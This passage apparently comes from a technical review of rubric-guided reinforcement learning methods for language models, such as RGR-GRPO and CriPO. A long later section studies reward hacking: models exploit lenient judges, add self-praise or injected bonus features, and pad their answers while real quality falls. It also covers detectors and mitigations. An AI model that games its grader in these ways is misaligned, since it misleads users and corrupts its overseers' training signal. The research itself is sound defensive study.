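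With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for training on the model's own solutions. Adding the DeepSeek-R1 solutions without shaping gave 44.4%, and shaping raised that to 47.8%. Removing the clip on the model's own rollouts produced the rest of the gain.

LUFFY also beat a baseline that imitates the same solutions first and does reinforcement learning afterwards, but software bugs had lowered the baseline's score of 48.2%. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in the code used for the imitation stage. The more damaging one let only the first part of each batch reach the optimizer. With both bugs fixed, imitation alone scored 52.2%, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 57.0%. LUFFY doesn't use the faulty code, and it scored 46.3% when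 Limozin and colleagues ran it once. With Llama-3.1-8B, which starts out weaker at mathematics, the corrected baseline scored 43.7%, while the best method that mixes the two kinds of training scored 21.5%. Imitating a strong model's solutions before reinforcement learning therefore seems better than mixing them into GRPO.

### Critique-GRPO: revising failed answers

In *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model revises its own answers instead of borrowing another model's. When none of its answers to a question is right, the model reads a critique of each one and tries again. It then trains on the original answers and a selection of the revisions, with LUFFY's shaping function applied to the revisions.

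The content of a critique strongly affects whether a model can correct itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a trained 7-billion-parameter model on questions it had failed in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its answer was wrong, it corrected itself on 7% of the questions. Telling it the right answer as well made no difference. A step-by-step critique of its reasoning raised the figure to 55%.

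On Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for a similar algorithm without critiques. Adding critiques and choosing the better revisions accounted for 1.3 points of the gain, and shaping for the other 3.1. About 70% of the gain from shaping came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the model solved seven more of the 40 problems.

### Factual and process criteria

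Bi and colleagues replace the critique with the rubric criteria that the answer failed. They had OpenAI's o3 write a solution to each of about 10,000 questions, roughly 70% of them in mathematics, physics or chemistry, and discarded the questions where its final answer was wrong. Then o3 wrote a rubric for each remaining question from its own solution and the known answer.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5 and belongs to one of two types. A factual criterion states a result, such as the value of an integral. A process criterion states a step that the solution needs, such as a particular substitution. The average question has 1.3 factual criteria and 3.4 process criteria. The reward is

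reward = 1, if the answer meets every factual criterion
reward = weighted share of all criteria met, otherwise

The trainers also deduct 0.0001 for each token beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-token answer loses 0.1.

The full-reward rule gives the model full credit for a right answer even if its reasoning differs from o3's. Process criteria therefore affect the reward only when the answer gets some fact wrong. The rule also needs at least one factual criterion. If a rubric had none, as might happen for an essay, every answer would earn the full reward of 1. So the method as published suits questions with known answers, for which a pass-or-fail check is also available.

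### One question through the loop

Suppose a block slides from rest down a smooth ramp 5 m high, then along a rough floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. How far along the floor does it go? The block stops when friction has used up its starting energy, so mgh equals the friction force 0.25mg times the distance, and the answer is 5/0.25 = 20 m. A rubric for this problem might look like this:

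| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that the block travels 20 m | Factual | 5 |
| Equates the starting energy with the energy lost to friction | Process | 2 |
| Gives the friction force as 0.25mg | Process | 2 |
| Shows that the mass cancels | Process | 1 |

The policy first writes seven answers, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, grades each one. Suppose all seven get the distance wrong and score 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The best answer sets everything up correctly but multiplies 5 by 0.25 instead of dividing.

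Because the best answer fails a criterion, the model revises it. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the failed criterion, and tells the model to satisfy that criterion. The failed criterion reveals the right answer, 20 m. The model corrects the division, and the revision earns 1. If the best answer had met every criterion, the model would have written an ordinary eighth answer instead.

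The update then uses all eight answers. Their average reward is about 0.36, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.64 and the answer it came from gets +0.14. The answers that earned 0.4 get +0.04, those that earned 0.2 get −0.16, and the one that earned 0 gets −0.36. Without the revision, a pass-or-fail reward would have given all the other answers zero. Bi and colleagues apply the shaping function to the revision, and they remove the clip and the KL penalty. As training progresses, more groups contain an answer that meets every criterion, so the share of revisions falls. RuscaRL, by contrast, withdraws its hints on a fixed schedule.

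RGR-GRPO can still revise an answer that has earned full reward. Suppose that later in training the model finds the block's speed at the bottom of the ramp, then its deceleration, and from these gets 20 m. This solution is valid, and the full-reward rule gives it 1. But it never equates the two energies, so it fails a process criterion and the model has to rewrite it. The rewrite can't earn more than 1, but it adds another solution by o3's route to the group, and the update will reinforce that solution if some of the other answers are wrong. So although the reward rule allows other routes, revision pushes the model back towards the one in the rubric.

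The loop can also reward poor reasoning. If the model copies "20 m" from the criterion and leaves the faulty working unchanged, the revision still meets the only factual criterion and earns 1. Bi and colleagues don't report how many revisions reach the right answer through sound steps. They also don't require a revision to improve on the original, though a revision that scores below the group's average gets a negative advantage.

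### Results on 12 benchmarks

The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| Outcome reward | 42.9% | 52.3% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against o3's solution | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Rubric reward alone | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.9% | 50.6% |
| LUFFY, with o3's solutions | 41.4% | 50.5% |
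| RGR-GRPO | 45.5% | 55.8% |

On the 7B model, the rubric reward improved on the outcome reward by 1.4 points, and the revisions added another 2.1. The abstract of *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* gives relative gains over the outcome reward: 7.0% in mathematics (about 4.6 points), 5.4% in physics (about 3.4), 8.4% in chemistry (about 3.6) and 6.6% in general reasoning (about 2.9).

The revisions contributed little on the two physics benchmarks. On PIQA, which tests everyday common sense about objects, RGR-GRPO scored 0.3 points below the outcome reward. On the physics part of SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, RGR-GRPO scored 45.4%, compared with 38.3% for the outcome reward and 45.8% for the rubric reward alone.

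Each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved every 40 steps. Choosing the best of ten inflates the scores of every method, most of all for methods whose scores vary more. If checkpoints varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten would be about 0.8 points above the average. The tables have no error margins, so readers can't easily tell how much of the 2.1-point lead could come from chance. The lead on the 3B model was 1.9 points, which makes pure luck less likely.

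LUFFY and Critique-GRPO did poorly in this comparison, although both had beaten ordinary training in their own papers. Bi and colleagues report that both runs collapsed after about 100 steps, with a sudden rise in entropy, response length and KL divergence. They attribute the collapse to guidance that differed too much from the model's own answers. That is possible, but settings that suited the original experiments may also have been wrong for this one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether revisions from a rubric are better than critiques or complete solutions.

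### Which parts of the method mattered

Bi and colleagues also trained versions of the 7B model with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rubric reward alone, factual criteria only | 53.5% |
| Rubric reward alone, all criteria | 53.7% |
| RGR-GRPO, revising in every group | 53.8% |
| RGR-GRPO without shaping | 54.5% |
| RGR-GRPO, factual criteria only | 55.2% |
| RGR-GRPO, complete | 55.8% |

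Process criteria make up 72% of all the criteria but add only 0.2 points to the rubric reward's score. One reason is probably the full-reward rule, under which they don't count when the facts are right. With 1.3 factual criteria per question, a reward based on facts alone is close to a pass-or-fail check, yet it scored 1.2 points above the outcome reward. This may be because the outcome reward used Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical expressions, on questions that also covered subjects such as history and economics. A language model is better at recognising a right answer in words. If that is the explanation, most of the rubric reward's advantage comes from more accurate marking rather than partial credit for reasoning.

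Process criteria add another 0.6 points when the model also uses them for revisions. But factual criteria alone gave RGR-GRPO a 1.7-point lead over the corresponding rubric reward, most of the complete method's 2.1-point lead. Factual criteria usually state all or part of the answer, so most of the benefit of revision seems to come from telling the model the answer.

This seems to conflict with the test by Zhang and colleagues, in which the right answer didn't help the model correct itself. The questions in that test were harder, since a trained model had failed each one four times. Another difference is that Bi and colleagues revise the best of seven attempts, which may need only a small correction.

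The run without shaping is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify what replaced the shaped value. In LUFFY, the unshaped value is the token's probability p. In the equations for RGR-GRPO, it is the ordinary importance ratio, which starts at 1. If the unshaped run used the ordinary ratio, shaping made the training update on every token in the revision at most a quarter as strong, and the 1.3-point gain may come from training less on the revisions.

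### Whether the model explores more

Bi and colleagues claim that RGR-GRPO sustains exploration and overcomes the limits of on-policy training, and they cite pass@k and entropy as evidence.

The pass@k experiment used answers to SciBench problems sampled at a temperature of 1.0. As k grew, the base model caught up with the model given standard on-policy training, and by k = 64 it was ahead in mathematics, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The RGR-GRPO model stayed ahead of the standard one at every k in physics, chemistry and mathematics. This is good evidence that the RGR-GRPO model solves more problems when it has many attempts, but weaker evidence that the revisions are responsible, because RGR-GRPO also uses a different reward. The discussion gives no pass@k result for the rubric reward alone, which would separate the two effects. Yue and colleagues found crossovers at 128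 attempts or more on some benchmarks, so testing up to several hundred attempts would also be useful.

The evidence from entropy is contradictory. According to the main text, entropy collapses under the rubric reward alone, but under RGR-GRPO it drops early and then fluctuates between 0.2 and 0.4. Yet an appendix on stability describes the two methods' curves for entropy, response length and KL divergence as "nearly identical". The appendix compares both methods with LUFFY and Critique-GRPO, whose entropy exploded, and on a scale wide enough to show the explosions, a curve at 0.3 and one near zero could look much the same. That may explain the wording, but the same curves can't show both that RGR-GRPO explores much more than the rubric reward alone and that the two methods behave alike.

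The runs also differed in ways that affect entropy directly. The rubric-only run had a KL penalty of 0.001, and RGR-GRPO had none. Bi and colleagues write that RGR-GRPO used an entropy bonus of 0.01 and removed the clip, while the on-policy baselines used the training software's default settings. If the baselines lacked the bonus, RGR-GRPO would have had higher entropy even without revisions.

These settings could also affect the scores. When Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and two normalisation terms from GRPO, also on Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose by 1.5 points, compared with the 2.1 points that RGR-GRPO gained over the rubric reward. But the version of RGR-GRPO that revised in every group scored only 53.8%, presumably with the same looser settings. Either the settings helped little here, or the unnecessary revisions cancelled their benefit. A run with the rubric reward,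 the looser settings and no revisions would show whether the settings helped, and it would take less compute than RGR-GRPO.

### The variance "theorem"

Bi and colleagues revise only when the best answer fails a criterion, and they offer a theorem to justify this check, which they call "a necessary component" for stable training. In the proof, they argue that a revision comes from a different distribution than the model's ordinary answers, because its prompt contains extra information. Importance sampling has higher variance when the two distributions differ more, so including a revision in an update raises the update's variance. The check avoids this added variance when the group already contains a perfect answer.

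At most, the argument would show that fewer revisions mean less variance. That doesn't prove the check is necessary, because a trainer could also reduce variance by giving revisions less weight, using them on a fixed schedule, or leaving them out.

The variance step also describes a different method from the one in the paper. Importance sampling becomes erratic when the denominator of the ratio, the probability of the text under the prompt that produced it, is sometimes tiny compared with the numerator. RGR-GRPO doesn't divide by that probability. Its weight is p/(p + 0.1), which always lies between 0 and 0.91 and so can't cause the extreme updates described in the proof. Yan and colleagues, who introduced this shaping function, give an informal argument that it reduces variance. However, it introduces bias because the update no longer corrects for the extra information in the prompt, and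 the proof doesn't account for this.

The proof also assumes that if a group contains one perfect answer, the policy is "already optimal". But a policy with a success rate well below 20% could still produce one perfect answer in seven, and a revision could still be useful for such a question.

The ablation supports the check better than the theorem does. Revising in every group lowered the average score by only 2 points, to 53.8%, so the check seems to improve the result rather than prevent a collapse.

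### Outside tests and successors

No outside group appears to have repeated the main experiment. The closest is a comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which RGR-GRPO beat GRPO but did worse than training on a response-level rubric score without revisions. Other differences between those runs may account for part of the gap.

HeRL, a related method introduced in *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026), has had a more favourable test. Like RGR-GRPO, it has the model revise its attempts using the criteria they failed, but it trains only on the original attempts and the revisions that succeed. It also gives a bonus to answers with more potential for improvement. In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared HeRL with other methods on five medical and scientific test sets, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

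| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation of rubric-guided answers | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| Self-distillation from the full rubric | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| Rubric reward alone | 61.2% | 69.1% |
| RuscaRL | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| HeRL | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| CriPO | 64.1% | 72.4% |

HeRL gained 1.8 and 1.6 points over the rubric reward alone, close to the 2.1 points that Bi and colleagues report for their revisions. RuscaRL also beat the rubric reward on all five test sets with both models, a much better result than in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

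Xia and colleagues nevertheless object to training on answers written with the criteria in the prompt. These answers tend to start well, so the model learns to continue from a good start. At test time it has no criteria and may start worse, and it has had less practice at continuing from there. Their method, CriPO, instead keeps the model's best unguided answer as the training text. A second copy of the model acts as a teacher and is given the criteria that no answer in the group met. At each position in the best answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. About a third of the tokens account for 95% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so CriPO trains only on those.

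CriPO also fixes a problem that revising the best answer does not. Suppose four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Their advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. If only the two middle answers meet a criterion, the update discourages the behaviour that met it. Xia and colleagues found at least one such criterion in more than 25% of the questions throughout a training run on medical questions. CriPO finds the tokens that meet the criterion and removes the penalty on them, or replaces it with a small reward.

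They also measured how well a model can use failed criteria. They sampled four answers from the teacher, and the one with the highest reward met 43% to 64% of the criteria that the ordinary answers had missed, depending on the model and subject. RGR-GRPO makes only one revision per group, so many of its revisions probably leave some criteria unmet.

Other work relies more heavily on the teacher copy. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) shows the rubric to the teacher and trains the model on the teacher's token-by-token guidance, instead of turning the rubric into a single score. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that this kind of training beats the rubric reward on HealthBench for two model families. In Xia and colleagues' tests, however, self-distillation from the full rubric lowered the HealthBench score by about 10 points compared with no training.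 The rubrics and training details differed, so the method may be sensitive to them. *RELAY* (2026) combines the rubric reward with a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, and drops the teacher once the model stops getting closer to it.

### Exploration or distillation

If RGR-GRPO promotes exploration, the model finds new solutions through its own attempts and is rewarded for the ones that work. If it is a form of distillation, the model learns solutions that came from o3. Pass@k can't distinguish between these explanations because Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises it too.

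There is a good case that revision distills o3's solutions into the model. The rubrics come from those solutions, and the process criteria name the equations and substitutions that o3 used. When the model revises an answer to meet them, it rebuilds part of o3's solution in its own words. Bi and colleagues also report that models at every stage of training answer more questions correctly with the criteria in the prompt. They take this as a sign that rubrics can improve exploration, but the same result would be expected if the criteria contain the answers.

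The comparison with LUFFY is weak evidence against distillation. LUFFY used o3's complete solutions, which contain more information than a list of failed criteria, and scored 5.3 points lower than RGR-GRPO. But the LUFFY run collapsed, and the corrected results of Limozin and colleagues suggest that LUFFY is a poor way to learn from a stronger model. Bi and colleagues had o3's solutions to all their training questions, so they could have built a much stronger baseline by fine-tuning the model on these first and then using the rubric reward.

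Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that revision can help without distilling a more capable model's reasoning. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, Critique-GRPO averaged 68.1%, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o (68.3%) and well above GRPO (63.8%). In another test, a weaker model wrote the revisions while seeing the known answers, and Qwen3-8B still reached 65.6%, 1.1 points above the best version without critiques.

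In RGR-GRPO's ablations, most of the gain from revision remained when the rubrics contained only factual criteria. The dataset already had a known answer to every question, so o3 may have added little to what the model saw during those revisions. I think the model works towards an answer it has been given and training keeps the attempts that succeed, which is neither pure exploration nor distillation of o3's reasoning.

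An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the revision prompt and keeping the rubric reward, the training settings and the rule for when to revise the same. In the first run, the prompt would only ask the model to try again. The second would add the known answer, the third would use criteria that the 7B model wrote from that answer, and the fourth would use o3's criteria. If the method works by distillation, o3's criteria should do clearly better than the model's own. If it works by exploration, the request to try again should produce much of the gain. If the known answer is what matters, the last three runs should have similar results.

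A second test would examine the solutions themselves. Yan and colleagues scored how much their models' solutions overlapped in wording with DeepSeek-R1's, from 0 to 100. The overlap was 57.5 after imitation, 44.8 after LUFFY and 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Wording would be a poor guide for RGR-GRPO, because the model writes the revisions itself. A judge could instead compare the methods used, on new problems that the trained model solves and the base model fails in several hundred attempts. If the model learned by distillation, most of those solutions should follow the route o3 takes on the same problems. If it learned by exploration, a fair number should take valid routes that o3 doesn't use.

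## Reward hacking, where rubric scores rise and answers get worse

Rubric training relies on a judge that applies the criteria correctly and a rubric that covers what matters. If either fails, a model can earn more reward without writing better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They found that a stronger judge gave far less false credit. But even with that judge, the trained model's answers usually lost to the original model's in comparisons that didn't use the rubric.

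### One judge for training, three for checking

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. In each field, one run used gpt-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and another used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The other training settings were identical.

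A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Training did not use the panel's scores, so any gap between them and the training judge's scores comes only from the grading.

Mahmoud and colleagues first compared the two training judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model.

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
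|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel gave the untrained medical model only about a quarter of the available marks. With so few criteria met, wrong passes on 10% of all criteria make up more than a third of the judge's passes, even though agreement is 83%.

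The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores (the average of F1 on passes and F1 on failures) of 79.4 to 81.3. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 80, and the weak judge, gpt-4o-mini, scored 75 to 76. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel's members, so the panel is a better check on the weak judge.

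### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had failed at the previous checkpoint and now passed. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

Here is a made-up example with one answer and four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge before | Judge now | Panel members who pass it |
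|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely diagnosis | 5 | fail | pass | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 3 | fail | pass | 0 of 3 |
| Explains a drug interaction | 2 | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | pass | pass | 0 of 3 |

The newly passed criteria have a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects one of them, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 30%. The drug interaction criterion doesn't count as a wrong credit because one panel member accepts it. The plain language criterion doesn't count toward either weight because the judge had already passed it.

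With gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 percentage points when models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak judge, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

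The rate is the share of new reward that is false, so it can rise even if the model collects no more false credit than before. If false credits stayed at 39 per checkpoint while genuine ones fell from 61 to 21, the rate would still rise from 39% to 65%. Late in the weak-judge runs, most of the new reward was false.

Early training did help. In medicine, the panel's score for the weak-judge model rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the figure in the paper's text is 25%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6% on HealthBench.

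Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only the panel's unanimous rejections. The rates would be lower bounds if the panel were always right when unanimous, but its unanimous verdicts match the experts' verdicts about as well as a single member's do.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four main runs, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks about taking ibuprofen.

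- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires advice to stop the drug and to get a kidney test. The answer mentions only stopping, and the judge passes it.
- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The criterion requires the answer to state that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The answer says only to avoid it, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion concerns harm to the kidneys. The answer discusses harm to the stomach, and the judge accepts it because both are side effects.

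The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of basic limits in rubric checking. It could also come partly from the method, since the same models described and sorted both judges' errors. Rubric writers can prevent many of the compound errors by giving each requirement its own criterion.

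### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the prompt and had the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how likely the same model found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

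They call this the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.3 without it, the gap is −0.51. If training raises the 0.3 to 0.4, the gap shrinks to −0.22.

Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not show that the panel's score had started to fall. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs, but the matching peaks are better evidence that the two are related, because any two curves that rise quickly and level off will correlate highly.

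Stopping training at the right moment gains little here. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The gap is also no help in detecting a bad rubric, because it only measures how closely the model follows the rubric it has. It would be a poor check on self-distillation from the rubric too, because that method closes the gap directly.

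The same test shows that training taught the model little of the rubric. The untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when its prompt included the rubric, while the best checkpoint of the weak-judge run scored 38% without the rubric in its prompt.

### Injecting a known bias and detecting its effects

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

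reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed format and self-praise. Other researchers have also found self-praise in ordinary rubric training, where it works much like the inflated self-checking that Xie and colleagues reported.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows when this began in each run and when an automatic detector estimated that it began.

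| Injected preference | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Set format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

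The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was less common in good ones. Features with a higher ratio tended to take over sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. A trainer could use this to decide which of a judge's known biases to fix first, though the evidence comes from only six runs of one small model.

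Reward hacking lowered scores on HealthBench. The model scored 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored higher than the one trained without a bonus, 10.5 to 8.5. Reward hacking can therefore go undetected on a general benchmark that uses a model as judge.

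The detector is a language model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training logs, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, then searches for the step where the change began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six. Hacking occurred in every run tested, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent doesn't repair the reward, so the trainers have to do that.

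### Credit for content that isn't there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies an extreme judging error, in which the judge gives an answer credit for something it leaves out entirely. In the paper's example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passes an answer that only mentions that guidelines vary by region.

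To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. On a second grading, gpt-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two models passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For gpt-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the pass rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but that is unlikely to explain most of the passes.

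One such error can reverse an update. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but the grader gave the top answer 0.2 of its score for content it doesn't contain. GRPO reinforces that answer because its score is above the average of 0.5. With correct grading it would score 0.4, below the new average of 0.45, and GRPO would discourage it.

MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion and uses the lowest:

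credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. An answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study covers the point but doesn't satisfy it. If the answer never mentions the sample size, it should get zero for coverage, however generously the judge scores satisfaction. The judge still gives all three scores, so the method depends on narrower questions being easier to judge. On most tasks, a small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, which tests whether the response contains the facts.

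On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with an answer key, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three models. Most of that gain doesn't require MetaRubric's evidence checks, since Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO with fewer normalisation terms, came within 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric. Removing the checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 points on a dental imaging benchmark. These are more direct estimates of what the checks add, though each comes from a single training run.

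### Letting a program check what it can

Another way to reduce judging errors is to use the judge less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Its method, RLR³, uses a program to check every criterion that concerns a definite value, such as a number, a time or a position in the image. A language model first extracts the value from the response without access to the correct value, so it can't copy it. The program then compares the extracted value with the correct one. A judge scores the remaining criteria without access to the image, because with the image it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

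Yu and colleagues tested this grading system on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The program checks reduced the share that wrongly passed from 21.2% to 18.0% for answers designed to fool the grader, and from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never reached a final choice. Accuracy on normal answers stayed at about 95%. The improvement is modest, and the program can only be as accurate as the extraction step, which still uses a language model.

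RLR³ also sets the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, so extra details can't make up for a missing essential. RGR-GRPO has a related safeguard, which gives priority to factual criteria. But answers that RLR³ sets to zero get no partial credit, so when every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, GRPO learns nothing from the group, as with a pass-or-fail check.

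Across 15 benchmarks, RLR³ scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on final answers, depending on the training data. Yu and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on the same rubrics with a judge doing all the grading, so these results don't show how much the program checks contributed.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it could see the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it couldn't.

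| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

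Unnecessary criteria make reward hacking worse. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the right answer, "Canberra", meets the one criterion for correctness but fails the two for style. A wrong answer in the preferred style meets two of the three criteria and scores higher. They propose testing each criterion before adding it. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits that answer to meet the criterion. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they leave the criterion out.

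The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the judges' instructions favored short answers. The judges had to rate conciseness, and the prompt told them to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of false claims rather than their share of all claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would lose points. In a separate analysis, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but did not have a higher error rate (−0.01). The model's answers seem to have become wordier without a higher error rate, though a patient would still read more false statements.

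The preference for the original model was also weaker on HealthBench conversations. Leaving out ties, the panel's majority preferred it on 57% of them, compared with 82% of the researchers' own prompts. Answers to the HealthBench conversations had grown less, to 1.7 times their original length versus 2.8 times for the researchers' prompts.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is correlational. The graders were all models, and each setup had only one training run. A more direct test would change the balance of the rubrics, retrain, and check whether the quality ratings recover.

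### All-or-nothing groups of criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, because a model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easy advice. One trained model wrote 2,165 characters before first saying to call an ambulance.

The remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation or other task. A group earns its full weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

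group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict.

ProRubric's scoring changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose a group has three criteria worth 2 points each. Under a sum, meeting the third criterion always adds 2 points. Under ProRubric, it adds 6 points if the answer already meets the other two and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, the average gain is 6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 points. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, the average gain is about 5.4 points.

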